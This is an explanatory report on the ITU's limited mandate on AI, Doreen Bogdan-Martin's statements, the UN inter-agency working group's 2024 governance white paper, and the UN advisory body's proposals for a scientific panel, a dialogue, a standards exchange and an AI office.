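# Doreen Bogdan-Martin and the ITU's role in the UN system's work on AI governance

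## What can the ITU and its Secretary-General decide about AI?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it became part of the UN system in the 1940s. It has 194 member states and is based in Geneva. Most of its work is technical. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, publishes standards for networks and helps poorer countries build them. Since 2017 it has also run AI for Good, a summit and online community on artificial intelligence. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, jointly lead the working group through which UN organisations coordinate on AI. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, has been the ITU's Secretary-General since January 2023.

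Neither Bogdan-Martin nor the ITU can make binding rules on AI. The ITU administers the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on the use of the airwaves, but its member states have given it nothing comparable for AI. Their resolutions allow it to study AI, develop voluntary standards and train people, mostly where AI relates to telecommunications. Whether it should do more was still in dispute when the member states met in Doha in November 2026.

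### An agency with its own members

The UN Secretariat is the UN's own staff, led by the UN Secretary-General (António Guterres since 2017). It carries out mandates from bodies such as the General Assembly. The ITU is a specialised agency, a separate international organisation with its own founding treaty, members, budget and elected head. An agreement links it to the UN, but the UN Secretary-General cannot give orders to the ITU Secretary-General, and the General Assembly cannot rewrite the ITU's mandate.

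The ITU Secretary-General sits with the heads of other UN system organisations on the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the UN Secretary-General chairs. The board's High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) coordinates policy and programmes across those organisations. The HLCP set up the working group on AI in 2020, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). Officials in these bodies can agree on how their organisations will work together, but they cannot commit governments to anything.

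The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all member states every four years. It elects the leadership, sets the strategy and finances, and adopts the resolutions that define what the agency may do. A Council of 48 member states governs between conferences. In spring 2026, the Council approved the operational plan for 2027 and endorsed a draft strategy for the conference in Doha, according to the ITU (2026). Radio, standards and development each have their own bureau. The member states elect the three bureau directors, so the Secretary-General runs the agency alongside colleagues she did not appoint. Companies, universities and technical groups can join the technical work as "sector members", but only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference.

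Bogdan-Martin headed the development bureau before she was elected Secretary-General in Bucharest in 2022, with the support of the US business association USCIB (2022). She ran unopposed for a second term in Doha. Pham (2026) reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that she received 164 of the 173 votes cast. Alexander (2026) notes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that until the Doha conference she was the only woman ever elected to an ITU leadership post.

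Bogdan-Martin has direct power over the ITU's staff and programmes. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes a review she started in 2025 of everything the ITU does on AI. Staff listed more than 100 activities, assessed each for priority, risk, funding and potential to grow, and considered which to expand, keep or end. They then regrouped the work under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. A Secretary-General can do all this without a vote, but the ITU had to ask the Council for the additional money the AI work needed.

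She can also call meetings and put proposals to governments, but the participants decide what comes of them. Two months before Doha, an ITU policy forum in Nassau adopted five Opinions on digital issues, which are non-binding according to IT-Online (2026). She does not decide on standards either. Members draft them in study groups and approve them under a procedure that the member states set. Countries and companies can ignore the standards unless national law or a contract requires them to comply.

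### What the resolutions allow

The conference that elected Bogdan-Martin also adopted the ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), the basis for the agency's AI work. The resolution grew out of a European proposal and a joint proposal by Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). ICT stands for information and communication technologies.

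Resolution 214 gives the ITU two tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and ICT, including studies and training on how AI can make networks more efficient. It should also foster the networks and services on which people can deploy AI. The Secretary-General has to focus the agency's efforts on these tasks, keep working with other UN agencies through platforms such as AI for Good, promote the sharing of advice with developing countries, and report to the Council every year.

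No clause assigns the ITU a task in AI safety, ethics or regulation, and the word "governance" does not appear. Even AI standards are mentioned only in a passage on the work of other organisations, including UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The ITU's mandate on AI expanded to include standards in October 2024, when its standardization assembly met in New Delhi. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) proposed a resolution on AI standards, and the assembly adopted one under virtually the same title, the ITU's *Resolution 101 (New Delhi, 2024)* (2024). The title covers AI "in support of" telecommunications and ICT. A standard for managing a mobile network with AI clearly fits that description, but a standard for testing general-purpose AI models fits only if the description is read more broadly. The ITU's members have been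 willing to read it that way. In March 2025 they adopted Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products.

The ITU's development conference adopted the third text, Resolution 91, in Baku in 2025. Egypt proposed it and won consensus after more than ten days of negotiation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* (2025). It directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, chiefly to developing countries. The ITU reports that this has meant using AI to plan digital infrastructure and cut its cost, and offering courses at its online academy and a chatbot that draws on the agency's own material to answer questions. Resolutions of this kind direct the ITU but do not legally require governments to regulate AI in a particular way.

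The agency's activities nevertheless reach well beyond telecommunications. It runs a course in which officials draft five-year AI governance plans for their countries, and it helps staff the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the intergovernmental Global Dialogue. The ITU justifies its programme by citing both its own members' resolutions and those of the UN General Assembly. That is a reasonable basis for helping with processes that the General Assembly created. But the governance work depends heavily on mandates from outside the ITU, and a member state that dislikes this work can fairly point out that Resolution 214 does not mention it.

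### The Doha conference

In its proposal for Doha, the United States sought to amend Resolution 214 to bar ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The proposal would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and deleted references to shared concerns. It was one of six proposals to amend the resolution that Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described on 2 November 2026 in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Rutkowski called the other five modest. They came from African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The United States had co-sponsored the drafts of both 2022 and 2024, so its proposal for Doha was a large change in position.

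The conference ran from 9 to 27 November. Delegations from 179 of the 194 member states attended, and 158 signed its Final Acts, the collected decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and to build technical expertise in developing countries. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) also reports an agreement to expand the agency's AI work.

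The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorised users, so the public could not check what had become of the American amendment. The reported outcome does not show what happened to it either, because a conference could expand work on standards and training, already the least contested parts of the mandate, while still forbidding work on governance.

### What Bogdan-Martin has argued

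Bogdan-Martin's statements go further than her mandate. In July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, she described three possible futures for 2030, the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, education and other matters (Bogdan-Martin, 2023, *AI for Good Global Summit*). In the first, AI helps to cure diseases, raise crop yields and rescue the goals. In the second, nobody restrains AI, millions of jobs are at risk, disinformation spreads, and social unrest and geopolitical instability follow. In the third, AI delivers its breakthroughs, but wealthy countries reap the benefits and power becomes far more concentrated.

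She attributed the good future to early action on global governance frameworks, the second to a failure to agree on regulation, and the third to guardrails that were too timid or left out too many countries. She also asked "Will we control AI more than it controls us?" and whether to pause giant AI experiments, but answered neither question. She called for inclusive, safe and responsible development, AI free of discrimination, and attention to the 2.7 billion people then offline.

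By the following spring, Bogdan-Martin (2024) had a more specific remedy, technical standards. In *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable*, she argued that they were a precondition for effective guardrails and the cornerstone of safe AI, and that there could be no trust without them. Standards are the part of AI governance where her agency has the most to offer, so the argument is convenient for the ITU, though that does not make it wrong. A standards body can specify how to test a model, but someone else has to decide which results are acceptable and what happens to a company that falls short.

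In May 2024 she said that AI's risks "keep us all awake at night" and that the ITU was now focusing much more sharply on governance, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2024). She named three necessary parts of any governance effort: standards, human rights and inclusion, and training for countries with little technological capacity. She called the concentration of AI in a few hands risky and ethically precarious. She also said 85% of ITU member states had no AI regulations or policies. She was more careful in her April remarks, where she said that 15% of the states that answered an ITU survey reported having an AI policy.

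Her warnings were shorter by July 2026, when she told GZERO Media (2026) that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real" but that the opportunities were real too. She named job losses, unequal access, trust and security as concerns, and called for a move "from principles to practice". She had made almost the same call in April 2024, which suggests that progress had been slow. At the opening in Doha she spoke mainly about connection. According to 汪's Xinhua report *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来* (2026), she said that about 2 billion people were still offline and that technologies were developing faster than institutions could adapt. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) quotes her as saying in the same speech that no country or institution could make communication networks resilient, secure and inclusive alone.

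Across these appearances, her emphasis shifted from open questions about where AI might lead to standards and governance, and then to implementation and access. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the audiences differed and a speech to telecommunications ministers will naturally focus on networks. Her concern with unequal access hardly changed. In her 2023 scenarios, a world where AI is safe but unequally shared counts as a failure, so she does not treat access as a lesser problem to address once AI is safe. She said little in her later remarks about how to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI systems.

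### AI for Good and the Global Commission

AI for Good is the platform most closely under her direction, and the ITU leads it with more than 50 UN partners. Its online community grew from 20,000 members in July 2023 to over 55,000 by March 2026. The 2026 summit, held together with a UN forum on the information society, drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

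The ITU held a day dedicated to governance at the summit on 29 May 2024. Government representatives and AI experts spent the morning in round tables on the state of the technology, on putting governance frameworks into effect, and on inclusion and trust. The ITU held a second governance day, called the AI Governance Dialogue, on 10 July 2025. Majed Al Mesmar, an Emirati regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, chaired it together (ITU, 2025). The chairs published their own summary of the discussion, which did not commit any government to anything. The ITU's event is separate from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created later.

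In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a standing group of leaders. Its first co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission's more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. The US and Chinese governments are not represented. The commission is meant to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it cannot make rules.

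Its model is the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker observes that after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population was still offline. The commission is hardly to blame for this, since it builds no networks, but its record gives little reason to expect quick results from a second advisory group.

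In an open letter to Bogdan-Martin, critics objected that the commission had no members from civil society or academia and that states and companies alone should not shape AI governance. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that organisations working with marginalised people are the first to hear about harm from AI. The commission's membership is hard to reconcile with Bogdan-Martin's own statement in May 2024 that all stakeholders deserve a voice.

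### The dispute over the ITU's scope

The main objection to a larger ITU role comes from internet politics and predates the current interest in AI. Governments share the running of the internet with companies, engineers and civil society through bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Alexander, who managed the handover of US oversight of ICANN as an American official, writes that the United States and its allies have defended this "multi-stakeholder" arrangement while Russia and China favoured government control. How far the ITU's responsibilities should extend was again the central issue before the Doha meeting, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, opposed proposals that would have extended the agency's work to internet architecture and the management of internet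 identifiers.

For AI, the worry is that questions now open to researchers, companies and campaigners would move into an organisation where only governments have the final vote. Some of those governments want tight state control of technology. Once an intergovernmental body takes up a subject, its members can also widen the mandate one resolution at a time, much as the ITU's members did for AI between 2022 and 2025.

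Defenders of the ITU can reply that it has no regulatory power over AI to abuse and that its standards are voluntary. Roughly 900 companies, technical groups and universities already take part in its work, ICANN itself has joined the development sector, and Bogdan-Martin has said that a multi-stakeholder approach is the only way forward. In 2024 she also appealed to fairness, arguing that a few firms and countries dominate AI, while developing countries that have no say in those firms do have a seat at the ITU.

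This reply is sound on the law but less reassuring on standards, because a voluntary standard can still become a condition of doing business. Philippe Metzger, who heads another standards organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that standards bring credibility and market access. At the ITU, those who do the work on standards gain the influence. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the foundation-model benchmark into a testing system, and a new ITU group on embodied AI (robots and similar machines) also has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei of the chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised.

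If Taddei is right, keeping the ITU's formal mandate narrow will not by itself protect the balance that critics want to preserve, because standards work would continue with fewer of them taking part. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, gave the US government similar advice before Doha in *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*. It argued that a capable leader was not enough in a member-run organisation, and that reflexively rejecting certain phrases would leave Washington out of the discussion.

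## How did the ITU and UNESCO lead the UN working group, and what did its white paper say?

The ITU and UNESCO led the UN working group on AI, to which more than 40 UN organisations belonged. Its main work on governance is a 2024 white paper, in which UN officials listed the treaties, standards and guidelines their organisations already had and considered how these could apply to AI. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, and Gabriela Ramos, an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, chaired the group during that work. Bogdan-Martin headed the ITU and sat on the CEB, the board that endorsed the paper. Governments did not negotiate the text, which is not binding.

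### From a road map to a working group

The ITU's lead goes back to a plan for helping developing countries, the UN Chief Executives Board's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019). ITU staff coordinated the drafting, with an independent contribution from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The plan sorted nine commitments by how well people understood the effects of AI. Where the need was clear, as with broadband, UN organisations were to act at once. In other areas, they were to gather evidence first or support experiments within limits.

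One measure in the road map was to review existing UN instruments with governments and find where they could not keep pace with AI. The white paper took up much the same task five years later, but among UN organisations. The CEB endorsed the road map in May 2019, and the ITU remained the focal point for carrying it out. The board has limited power even over its members, and the International Monetary Fund opted out of the endorsement because of its own mandate and legal status.

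In November 2019 UNESCO's member states asked it to prepare a global recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the UN Chief Executives Board's committee on programmes (HLCP) discussed the draft online on 29 July 2020. The board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) records that a drafting group led by UNESCO also proposed a working group on AI ethics, which UNESCO could coordinate. Members supported the idea, but some suggested covering AI issues beyond ethics, and others wanted to include biotechnology or broader digital questions. At the same meeting Preetam Maloor, an ITU official, reported separately on the road map.

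In October 2020 the HLCP created a temporary group on AI in general, led by ITU and UNESCO. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as combining the UN's "ethical and technological pillars". It joined the two agencies' existing work without requiring either to hand its own over to the other. Bogdan-Martin inherited the joint leadership when she became ITU Secretary-General more than two years later.

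The HLCP approved the group's terms of reference in March 2021, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. The group was to share information, build expertise inside the UN, contribute to existing efforts and help agencies cooperate on training for governments. Smaller teams worked on subjects such as procurement, education and justice. Membership later grew to more than 50 organisations, according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The group continued after its HLCP mandate ended in October 2025.

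### The 2022 principles

The working group's first major product was a set of ten principles for UN organisations that use AI. It based them on the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Artificial intelligence*, the HLCP approved the principles in July 2022 and the CEB endorsed them that September. They draw on ethics and human rights, cover an AI system's whole life cycle, and do not apply to governments or companies.

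The group surveyed UN organisations for the white paper and found that 37 were using AI or exploring its use. Of these, 76% had internal guidelines on AI. The rest had none, although the shared principles had been in place for about a year. The group recommended that organisations write guidelines or update the ones they had.

### How the white paper came about

At a joint session in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023, the HLCP and its sister committee on management, the HLCM, asked the working group to analyse which UN institutions and legal frameworks could serve the international governance of AI. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023) gives the session's subject as the use and governance of AI and related technologies. A separate task force under the HLCM would deal with the UN's own use of AI.

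The official version, document CEB/2024/1/Add.1, is the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Its annexes describe the method. Desk research began in early October 2023 and covered institutions chosen in consultation with the ITU, UNESCO and the CEB secretariat. Meanwhile, the group sent a survey to 57 UN organisations and received 45 responses. It then chose ten organisations for video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, favouring those with AI instruments, experience of complex global problems or plans to tackle the main risks.

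The CEB saw early survey results on 9 November, five weeks after the request. In December, the co-chairs of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group then preparing proposals on international AI governance, received the preliminary findings. The working group used the advisory body's interim report, published that month, for its own lists of risks and institutional functions. HLCP members later remarked on how well the two groups' documents agreed, but this agreement is weak evidence that either was right because each group had seen the other's work.

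The HLCP discussed the full draft in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024, with Ramos and Lamanauskas presenting it by video link. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), Ramos described the paper's purpose and the instruments the group had found, while Lamanauskas covered the lessons from existing institutions, the gaps and the recommendations. Members strongly supported the draft and raised further risks, including those to peace, financial stability and international shipping. The committee approved it subject to final changes.

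The white paper received final approval on 16 April, after a consultation across the UN system, according to a note in the advance version of the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). It then went to the board, which met in Santiago on 2 and 3 May. The session's three themes were the state of the world, organised crime and the coming Summit of the Future, according to the board's *CEB First Regular Session 2024* (2024). AI was not among them. The official version of the white paper states in one place that the board "welcomed" the paper and in another that it "endorsed" it.

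Bogdan-Martin promoted the white paper in her foreword to an annual ITU compendium of UN activities on AI, where she cited its more than 50 instruments and called it a collaborative effort led by the ITU and UNESCO. The published record of the drafting and the HLCP discussion features her deputy, Lamanauskas, not her. Agency heads and their deputies normally divide work this way, but she should not get personal credit for the analysis.

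### More than 50 instruments

The paper's three parts cover existing instruments, the functions AI governance needs, and lessons from how UN bodies make and revise rules.

For the first part, UN organisations named more than 50 instruments. Some deal with AI itself, as UNESCO's Recommendation does. Others deal with a related subject such as data or copyright, and these include the patent and copyright treaties. The rest deal with something broader that could include AI, such as the main human rights treaties, which protect privacy, free expression and fair trials whatever technology a state uses.

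The ITU's entry covers over 100 published AI standards and 120 more in development. The examples are mostly close to its core business, such as AI in telecommunications operations, network management and smart cities. The working group argued that technical standards can shape AI products by setting requirements for explainability, robustness and fail-safe design. It also acknowledged that market forces may give companies too little reason to adopt standards for basic research, and that civil society and developing countries need a larger part in writing standards.

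None of the instruments that the group marked as legally binding is specifically about AI. They are older treaties and agreements on subjects such as human rights, labour, aviation and biological weapons, while the instruments on AI are recommendations, guidance and voluntary standards. The count of 50 therefore shows that existing rules apply to AI, but it is a poor measure of how much control anyone has over AI's development. For example, a human rights treaty can oblige a government to protect people from a discriminatory hiring system without specifying which tests a new model must pass.

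The list also depends on what each organisation chose to report. The group said it had not assessed the quality of the instruments or classified them legally. It marked the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement on reducing disaster risk, as binding. The list can help a ministry find out which instruments exist, but not which ones work.

### The functions of AI governance

The second part covers functions that governments need and in which the group saw gaps: a shared scientific assessment of AI, a way to agree on norms, a way to coordinate and enforce regulation, and help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. The group matched each function with existing institutions.

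The working group used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence, as its example of scientific assessment. It argued that an independent group of experts from many disciplines could do something similar for AI, where a few companies control much of the information about new capabilities and safety. Its example for agreeing norms was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. That treaty succeeded partly because it addressed a specific problem, and the group suggested that countries might reach agreements on particular uses of AI sooner than a general one.

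The group's model for shared research was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share the cost of equipment that few countries could afford alone. The group proposed similar cooperation on AI for public purposes such as health and climate. It cited an estimate that training a large language model cost $2.4 million to $4 million, and figures showing that industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while universities produced three.

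### What aviation, shipping and nuclear inspection can teach

Regulation and enforcement are the hardest of these functions, and here the group compared three UN-linked organisations.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for flight. Its Council adopts them by a two-thirds majority, and member states must comply or notify ICAO of their differences. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation, but it cannot punish them. Much of the pressure to comply comes from national regulators. Citing a report by Robert Trager and others, the working group noted that US authorities can keep a flight out of American airspace if it does not meet ICAO standards. An airline that wants to serve the United States therefore has a strong reason to follow those standards.

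The International Maritime Organization similarly audits states against shipping standards and makes recommendations, without enforcement powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, has legally binding agreements with states that let its inspectors verify that they are keeping their promises not to spread nuclear weapons. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which has enforcement powers.

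The group saw two obstacles to copying these arrangements, one of them political. Countries spent decades reaching agreement on safety in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, and an aircraft may not fly until it meets the safety criteria. Countries still disagree about how safe an AI system must be and how to regulate it, while companies release new models rapidly.

The other obstacle is that AI systems are more diffuse than the aircraft, ships and nuclear material that inspectors can examine. Some are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. In an annex, the group added that people can run compressed versions of some models on an ordinary laptop, which makes it difficult to track every copy. A certificate for the original model would not show what somebody later did with a copy.

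This second argument is strong for models already in circulation but weaker for models still in development. The working group observed that a handful of countries host most of the companies that build AI models, supply chips and run cloud services. Inspectors would have far fewer places to visit before a release than after it. The group did not connect the two points, but it saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems. It also thought the older organisations could offer practical lessons about how many auditors are needed, what skills they need, how states vote on standards and what happens after a failed audit.

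### Rules that can keep up

The third part covers participation and speed. In the International Labour Organization, unions and employers help set standards on an equal footing with governments. The board of UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV, includes people living with the virus. The World Health Organization takes technical advice from companies on AI in health, but experts filter the advice and member states make the final decision, so that companies do not vote on the rules that apply to them.

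Speed is harder to achieve. The ITU has a fast-track procedure that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks. A treaty on seafarers' working conditions lets amendments take effect unless states opt out, which avoids a new round of ratification. The working group recognised, however, that a quick procedure for a small project or a technical annex does not carry over easily to negotiations among all UN members. It suggested regional or sector-specific approaches where general agreement would take too long.

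The working group also considered how organisations prepare for crises. The World Food Programme's work on food crises suggested that early action depends on common forecasts, agreed thresholds, clear roles and money ready to spend. To act early on AI, governments would first have to agree on what to measure, which the group expected to be difficult.

### A toolbox and a network

The paper ends with six general and nine specific recommendations. The general ones include basing AI governance on international law and human rights, building on existing UN work, matching safeguards to the type of system, and linking AI policy with data policy.

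The shared toolbox is the most concrete recommendation. UN organisations would present their AI instruments as one organised collection, so that governments would not have to search dozens of agencies for guidance. The group also called for more AI expertise inside the UN and better links between its policy databases. It wanted "sandboxes", controlled settings in which governments, companies and researchers could develop ways to assess AI risks. Other recommendations concerned foresight and investment in skills, data and computing power for countries that are falling behind.

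The organising idea is a "networked approach" in which no single agency would govern AI. Each would handle the part closest to its mandate and coordinate with the others. UN agencies already work this way on cybersecurity. The ITU helps countries build response teams and develops technical standards, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, human rights bodies handle rights, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs covers state conduct that threatens international security.

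A good argument for this approach is that medical devices and self-driving cars raise different problems, and existing agencies know those fields. The approach also suits the organisations that recommended it. The group began its research during a debate about whether the world needed a new AI institution, and it surveyed bodies that might lose influence to one. Their experience is relevant evidence, but the survey did not compare the performance of a network with that of a central agency. A network also leaves unclear who should act when a general-purpose model creates a danger that falls under no agency's mandate, or under several.

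### Catastrophic risk, enforcement and military AI

The working group's summary mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, in its opening sentence. The group's recommendations on the subject call only for deliberation on whether the UN system can play a role in addressing existential risks and complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. The group did not set a threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release, or propose a procedure for stopping its development or a body to make that decision.

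The survey helps explain this. Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and the widening digital divide among the top three AI risks for the UN to address. Misinformation, rapid deployment without adequate safeguards and cybersecurity came next. Nearly all organisations wanted to prioritise building the capacity of public administrations. Respondents were choosing priorities for the UN system, and many work on development, health or rights, so their ranking does not estimate which AI risks could do the most damage.

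The group called for flexible decision-making and rapid funding in extreme incidents, such as a large AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. It drew on the UN refugee agency's experience of mobilising emergency money and on the ITU's fast-track process for standards. Emergency money could help with recovery. The ITU's process takes five weeks, which is quick for a technical standard but far too slow to contain an attack in progress.

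The group acknowledged that the UN is weak on enforcement, which depends on governments' legal powers, resources and willingness to act. Companies report on AI safety voluntarily and without common measures, and people harmed by AI have no internationally coordinated route to redress. The group raised the possibility of standardised disclosures and of an international or regional committee to hear complaints from people who had exhausted domestic remedies, but it did not specifically recommend either.

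Military AI received the least practical attention. The paper calls lethal autonomous weapons a threat to peace, and it lists both the treaty rule that states must review the legality of new weapons and the convention that bans biological weapons. But it proposes no limits on autonomous weapons. The group suggested separating public-interest uses of AI from more commercial or military ones so that governments could agree on the public-interest uses sooner. In the March discussion, Lamanauskas named international security as a gap in AI governance and said member states were discussing it.

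## Why did the UN create new AI bodies when the working group already existed?

The working group could coordinate UN organisations, but it could not give governments independent scientific advice or a place to discuss AI policy with one another. It consisted of UN officials and reported to a committee of UN officials. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked an advisory body of outside experts how the world should govern AI. Governments took up two of the advisory body's main ideas, the Panel and the Dialogue, in the Compact of September 2024.

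Neither of those bodies took over the working group's job. It is less clear whether the UN Secretariat's new digital office did, because it also coordinates UN organisations. The HLCP ended the group's mandate in October 2025, and the ITU and UNESCO have since kept it going outside the committee.

### The advisory body

António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 candidates. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI, co-chaired it. Members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their employers. Neither Bogdan-Martin nor Lamanauskas was a member.

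The body's terms of reference, which appear in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. They also required the body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures, which made a new agency harder to propose. A small secretariat supported the members from the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, who was also a member.

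The ITU had several ways to give the advisory body its views. The most direct was the white paper, which the HLCP considered in March 2024 as a contribution from the whole UN system, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024). The advisory body counted that HLCP session among its consultations, along with the ITU's AI for Good summit in May. It also held two expert sessions on standards, the ITU's strongest subject.

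The UN AI Advisory Body's consultation of the ITU shows that the ITU had access, but it is weak evidence of influence, because many others were consulted too. The body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 sets of expert discussions with over 500 participants. Its members and staff also consulted people at Davos, in Silicon Valley and at a Moscow university.

### Seven recommendations

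The body published its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). One of its main complaints was that most countries had no part in international work on AI. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The working group could do little about this because its members were agencies, not governments.

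The body recommended a scientific panel that would report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It also recommended a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments and others would compare their approaches. Governments could also voluntarily share information there about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

Three more recommendations concerned resources. A network of training centres would share expertise and computing power, and a global fund would help countries that could not afford computing, data or testing tools. The body cited estimates that building AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. A data framework would set common definitions and principles for the data companies use to train AI.

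The remaining two recommendations, a standards exchange and an AI office, affected the ITU most directly.

### The standards exchange

The ITU is one of several organisations that set AI standards. The most important others are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often work jointly, and the engineers' association IEEE. The advisory body counted 117 AI standards from these organisations by June 2024, up from three in 2018. The working group had credited the ITU alone with more than 100, so the two groups must have defined an AI standard differently.

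The body found that the standards lacked agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", and that technical standards often had little connection to the ethical principles they were supposed to serve. It proposed an exchange where standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps, but the UN would not write additional standards.

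*Governing AI for Humanity* suggested that the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE could jointly lead a first AI standards summit and hold a follow-up every year. UNESCO, the OECD, the UN human rights office and others would add economic, ethical and human rights expertise. This suited the ITU, which could take a leading role without claiming authority over its rivals.

The ITU could act on the idea without waiting for the General Assembly. An ITU briefing for member states (2026) lists an International AI Standards Exchange with ISO and IEC. The exchange includes a database, news and networking, with training planned for 2026. The database resembles the register that the advisory body wanted. Judging the standards' quality is harder, because the organisations in the exchange would have to criticise one another's work.

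The advisory body also thought safety standards could be useful beyond the exchange, as a basis for monitoring and verification by an international agency if governments later created one.

### An office in the UN Secretariat

The proposed AI office would report to the UN Secretary-General. It would support the panel, the dialogue and the other new initiatives, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and help the UN "speak with one voice". The advisory body wanted a small office that drew on existing staff, including people on loan from the ITU and UNESCO. It also suggested a steering committee to review progress every three months, led by the office together with the ITU, UNESCO, the UN trade and development body UNCTAD and others.

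The body gave two reasons for putting the office in the Secretariat. A single office would cost less than having different organisations support each initiative, and it would have connections across the UN without belonging to any one part of it. The second reason is also an argument against leaving the job to the ITU. The body noted that UN agencies deal mainly with specialised ministries, the ITU with those for telecommunications and UNESCO with those for education, science and culture. AI policy now involves many other parts of government.

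However, moving coordination to the Secretariat would not have given the coordinator much more power. Like the working group, an AI office would have depended on the cooperation of agencies that the Secretary-General does not control. The body described the task as "soft coordination".

### Why the body did not propose an AI agency

During consultations, some people asked the advisory body for a new institution with "muscle and teeth". It decided against recommending one, concluding that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

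The body did describe what could change that judgement. Possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, and the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. It also mentioned signs of "superintelligence", which it said was not present in the AI systems of 2024. It warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, they might respond too late.

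This warning is hard to reconcile with the decision to wait. The body proposed that the scientific panel watch for danger and the dialogue discuss incidents. But it did not define how anyone would measure the thresholds, and it left member states to decide whether to begin creating an agency. The arrangement might give governments earlier notice of a dangerous system, but nobody would have the authority to stop it.

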